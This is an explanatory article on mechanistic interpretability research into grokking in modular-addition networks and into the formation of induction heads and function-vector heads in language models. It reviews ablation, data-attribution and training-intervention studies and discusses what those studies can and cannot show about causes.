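*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies come from. It uses addition modulo 23, which has 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron starts as a random mixture of all of them. When the starting weights are small, each frequency grows separately and speeds up as it gets larger, so one that starts out stronger and with its input and output waves better aligned ends up far ahead of the rest. The paper proves this for neurons that square their input and reports the same one-frequency pattern in networks with ordinary neurons.

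To produce grokking, the researchers trained a network on three quarters of the sums and used weight decay. At first, several frequencies grew in each neuron, and the mixture fitted the training data. The network also got mirror images of training sums right, such as 8 + 3 after training on 3 + 8, but failed on the other unseen sums. Next, the leading frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the main influence, and test accuracy slowly approached 100%.

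On this account, memorisation can consist of leftover frequencies in the same neurons that later perform the rotation, rather than a separate circuit. When the test loss dropped, the weights in Nanda and colleagues' transformer were shrinking sharply, while those in He and colleagues' network were still growing overall. In both networks, training removes what interferes with the general solution, but the boundaries between the three phases vary from network to network.

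Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, showed that a network can change a lot while its training loss hardly moves. They trained 20 networks to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 31, and looked at steps 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had fixed before these runs. Within it, each network got every training sum right and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to between 92% and 98%. The share of variation in the neurons' activity that depended only on a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

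The loss was flat at around 1.5 nats, so it could still fall further. A network can rank the correct answer first on every training sum and still give it only modest probability. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also froze the hidden neurons at various steps and fitted a new output layer to them, using only the training sums. With the new layer, accuracy on unseen sums first reached 90% at step 6,500, over 3,000 steps earlier than with the network's own output layer. The hidden neurons thus supported generalisation before the whole network generalised.

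This order may not be universal. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's transformers, the refitted output layer reached 50% accuracy later than the network itself. Their training method is also unusual, because each step has a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. When they switched to a more conventional update for the hidden layers of deeper networks, those networks still generalised, but their training loss fell at the same time. The experiments show that a network can learn while its training loss is flat, but not how often this happens.

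### Predicting when induction heads form

He and colleagues' result makes it possible, under their conditions, to predict from the starting weights which frequency a neuron will adopt. Predicting when a phase change will happen is a separate problem. For induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues found that two training settings are enough for a good estimate:

tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Here B is the batch size, the number of texts the model processes per weight update, and C is the context length, the number of tokens in each text. With B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. Each update uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the heads should start to form after roughly 390 updates. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%.

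To get the formula, Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50 to 350 million weights under many combinations of settings. They also used existing checkpoints of the Pythia language models, with up to 7 billion weights. For each model they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head over training and took the first bend in the curve as the time of emergence. Model size made no significant difference to this time, which agrees with Olsson and colleagues' observation that models of very different sizes go through the phase change at about the same point.

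Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This is partly because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, which also appear in the formula. Since the number of tokens per update ranged from about 500 to 2 million, even a crude rule would produce a fairly high correlation. Better evidence that the pattern is stable comes from six combinations of settings that were each run from three random starting points, with similar times within each combination.

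Olsson and colleagues' small models, which were not part of the study, allow a rough check of the formula. They had a context of 8,192 tokens and processed about a million tokens per update, which makes B about 128. For these values, the formula predicts that induction heads will start to form at about 0.4 billion tokens, but the phase change came at about 1 to 3 billion. The comparison is inexact because the context is four times as long as the longest that Aoyama and colleagues used to measure the effect of context length, the training data differ, and the slow increase in the learning rate may have delayed the heads. Even so, the formula's constants may not carry over to other ways of training.

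Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to training settings and did not derive it from the induction circuit. It has no terms for attention heads or for how one head's output feeds another. A mechanistic prediction would have to start from how training strengthens the previous-token head and the induction head, and calculate how long the pair takes to form.

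## What happens when researchers intervene

Induction heads form just as language models get better at using context, but both changes could result from the models learning to combine layers. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that an induction head needs only one layer.

### Induction heads in a single layer

In an ordinary transformer, the key at "Drive" can represent "Privet" only if an earlier layer has put that information there. With the "smeared key" change, each head blends the key at every position with the key one position earlier:

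new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. When s is close to 0, the key at "Drive" is almost entirely the key for "Privet". At the next "Privet", a head in the first layer can therefore attend to "Drive" and copy it.

If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models with smeared keys might go through it sooner. If induction heads are only one of several sources, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. In the experiment, one-layer models with smeared keys acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier with smeared keys than without them.

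The smeared-key experiment counts against the alternative explanation, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine. However, smeared keys let every head use the previous token for any purpose, so the experiment does not change induction heads alone. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context. They consider it weak evidence about large models, which may also have other mechanisms.

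### Removing attention heads

A more direct test is to ablate attention heads in a trained model and measure how much the token-loss difference falls. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 of these ablations. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for nearly all the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

Olsson and colleagues consider their ablations of small models with MLP layers only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. Some of that learning may come from attention heads and neurons working together, in which case the damage from removing a head doesn't measure that head's contribution alone. Ablation can also understate a head's contribution when another head does similar things, and a rescaling step before the unembedding can hide the loss further. Olsson and colleagues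 report no ablations of their full-scale models.

### Function-vector heads and few-shot accuracy

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran ablations on 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights to compare induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output compactly represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. For instance, after a list of words paired with their opposites, such a head's output might represent "give the opposite".

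To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. A head scored highly if this made the correct answer more likely, and they selected the top 2% of heads.

Few heads were in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors. Seven of the 12 models had none, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads scored higher on induction than about 90–95% of all heads. Removing a large share of the heads with high induction scores therefore removes many function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt ignored this overlap, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did,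 but the drop could have come from losing either induction heads or function-vector heads.

They therefore repeated the ablation of induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion weights, removing induction heads now affected few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the difference between the two ablations grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. They tested the models on 19 tasks, none of which they had used to select the function-vector heads.

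The token-loss difference showed the opposite pattern. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had little more effect than removing random heads. This does not contradict the strong result of Olsson and colleagues, which concerns models without MLP layers.

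These findings undermine the claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in large models, if in-context learning means few-shot learning. They do not contradict the causal result for small attention-only models, or the claim that induction heads contribute to the token-loss difference, which Olsson and colleagues used to measure in-context learning. It is still unknown whether induction heads account for most of that difference in large models, and the shrinking gap gives little reason to assume they do.

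The spared heads had fairly high induction scores themselves, so the findings also don't show that large models can learn from examples without any induction. A head can pass the induction test on random tokens and also do something more abstract. Olsson and colleagues found such a head in their model with 13 billion weights. They gave the model lines that each paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number that depended on the combination of categories. When the model had to predict the number, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination, even though the words differed.

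Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models through training, using eight checkpoints of each. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually.

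Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone that training replaces once a more effective mechanism is available. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They consider this explanation less likely because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much damage. But the stepping-stone idea does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

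### Changing the training data

Researchers can also intervene before the heads have formed. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training text affected the weights of a particular induction head. They then retrained models with 14 to 160 million weights on altered data. When they left out the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, induction heads formed later or more weakly. When they repeated those texts, the heads formed sooner. Leaving out or repeating the same number of random texts had no such effect. The models all ended with similar induction scores, so the influential texts mainly affected how quickly the heads formed.

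Many of these influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". They were spread evenly through training, not concentrated around the jump. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential texts from steps 1,400–1,500 with influential texts from earlier or later in training, and all of these replacements worked better than random ones. Induction scores rose even when the model learned from only a random 5% of the texts in the window. No special batch of data seems to trigger the jump. Chen and colleagues think that the model steadily accumulates what it needs, and that repetitive texts make the jump happen sooner.

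Chen and colleagues' interventions also moved the models' in-context learning in the same direction as the induction scores. They call this direct causal evidence but concede that hidden confounders are possible. Removing repetitive text, for example, also deprives a model of practice at other skills it can learn from repetition. Their result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's finding about few-shot accuracy because they measured in-context learning differently, by comparing the loss early and late in a text.

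Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads with a method called Bi-Induct. They mixed short strings of random tokens, each followed by a copy, into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. Some versions used reversed copies. The strings became rarer during training until they disappeared. Models of the same size trained with the same amount of computation.

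In the two smaller sizes, the best version of Bi-Induct produced slightly more heads with positive induction scores than ordinary training did (5 against 3, and 8 against 7), and they appeared in earlier layers. Few-shot results hardly changed. In the 1-billion-weight model, ordinary training produced more of these heads (12 against 6) and did better on simple tasks, such as capitalising a word. The evidence that stronger induction heads need not improve few-shot learning therefore comes mainly from the smaller models. Even there, the copied strings replaced ordinary text and made the models worse at predicting new text, which may have cancelled out a benefit.

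Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores from each layer. The table shows the resulting change in average few-shot accuracy on the simple tasks, relative to the intact model. The Bi-Induct columns are for the version with forward copies only.

| Model size | Ordinary training, induction heads removed | Ordinary training, random heads removed | Bi-Induct, induction heads removed | Bi-Induct, random heads removed |
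|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt performance in every case, and most in the ordinary models. Sabry and Belz infer that Bi-Induct creates redundant induction heads, so the model depends less on any one of them. The results for the smallest model are noisy enough that removing random heads produced a 17% gain.

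Sabry and Belz's ablation is comparable only to Yin and Steinhardt's initial ablation, which also lowered few-shot accuracy, so the table does not necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt. Sabry and Belz chose heads by induction score alone and did not spare function-vector heads. They also removed at least one head from every layer, including layers without a strong induction head. Their simple tasks come from the same collection that Yin and Steinhardt used to identify function-vector heads.

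### Training only three numbers

Researchers can use a toy model to check whether an induction head depends on anything else the network learns. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model on lists of labelled items. Each list was followed by one of its items again, and the model had to produce the matching label. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions such as starting from zero weights, 19 numbers are enough to describe all the weights throughout training, regardless of the model's size.

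Only three of the 19 numbers grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the repeated item attend to the matching label, and the third turns that label into the output. When Muşat and colleagues let training change only these three, the induction head still formed, and slightly sooner, so the circuit can form in this model without any other learning.

Muşat and colleagues also derived that the time induction heads take to form in the toy model grows with the square of the context length. But in Aoyama and colleagues' formula for language models, doubling the context length reduces the number of updates needed by about 35%. One possible reason for the difference is that the toy model learns only from the last position in each sequence, while a language model learns from every position.

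### Removing frequencies from the addition network

Nanda and colleagues tested their account of modular addition by deleting frequencies from the logits. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it at all. In four more networks, deleting all the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

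Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the main network's loss by 70%, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000007. The network already gave every correct answer a probability of almost 1, so the practical gain is negligible, but the drop suggests that the other frequencies contribute only noise.

These tests act on the network's output. Waves at the key frequencies make up nearly all of the logits, so deleting those waves would ruin the answers however the network had computed them. Tests on the neurons give better evidence about how the network computes its answers. Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with the formulas that describe them, and the loss rose by only 3%. When they kept only the parts of those formulas that represent the cosine and sine of the summed angle, the loss fell by 77%. This is good evidence that the later part of the network relies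 on the summed angle.

### Weight decay and the amount of data

Nanda and colleagues also trained networks without weight decay or any other form of regularisation (a method that discourages overfitting). These networks memorised the training sums but never grokked. In a typical run without weight decay, the excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the rotation circuit never formed. Networks trained with weaker weight decay grokked more slowly.

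Other kinds of regularisation had mixed results. Networks grokked in all three runs with 20% dropout and all three with 50%. They never grokked with an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Nanda and colleagues speculate that rotation has to be spread across many neurons, which this penalty discourages.

The amount of data mattered as much. With 10% or 20% of the possible sums, the networks did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. They grokked with 30–50% and generalised at once with 60% or more. The amount of data also mattered when Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model to predict repeated sequences, a task that produces induction heads. With fresh sequences at every step, the model went through a phase change in which training and test loss fell together. With only 512 sequences, it grokked. The long delay after memorisation therefore depends on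 limited data, but sudden improvement does not.

Varma and colleagues explained such results in 2023 as a competition between circuits that differ in efficiency, meaning how large their weights must be to produce equally confident answers. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas a general method needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. Memorisation is therefore more efficient on small datasets, but above some amount of data the general method becomes more efficient and weight decay favours it.

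Barez and colleagues report that this account led to two predictions, which Varma and colleagues then confirmed. In "ungrokking", a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. In "semi-grokking", a network trained on an amount of data near the threshold generalises late and only partly. Successful predictions support the account more strongly than a good fit to known results, because nobody could have adjusted it to match results that were not yet known.

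Some of Nanda and colleagues' results with other moduli fit this account. Their networks trained on sums modulo 53, which has fewer sums to memorise, never generalised at the usual weight decay but grokked when it was five times as strong. Networks trained on 30% of the sums modulo 401 generalised at once, but those trained on 10% never did, even though they had about 16,000 examples, four times as many as the main network. The threshold evidently depends on the task as well as the number of examples.

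Grokking does not always require weight decay. Power and colleagues' best-known run, on division, did not use it. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues linked grokking without weight decay to "slingshots", bursts of instability that the training method produces. Nanda and colleagues suspect that slingshots, like weight decay, favour simpler solutions and so can replace it. Slingshots are not necessary either, since many of Nanda and colleagues' own one-layer networks grokked without them.

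### Why ablation does not show what caused the jump

Ablating an induction head in a finished model can show that the model depends on it at that point in training. As Barez and colleagues point out, this does not establish that the formation of induction heads caused the ability to appear. The model may have acquired the ability by other means and come to rely on the head later.

Ablating a finished model can also lead to the opposite error, which is to miss a part that started an ability but is no longer needed. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, thousands of steps before function-vector heads appeared. Induction heads may have produced that early improvement, even though large models hardly need them for few-shot tasks at the end of training.

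Researchers can address the question of cause only by intervening on a circuit's formation. Barez and colleagues see the smeared-key experiment as such a test, since it changed whether and when the circuit could form, and in-context learning changed with it. A similar test for function-vector heads would be to suppress induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still develop. Yin and Steinhardt propose an experiment of this kind as future work.
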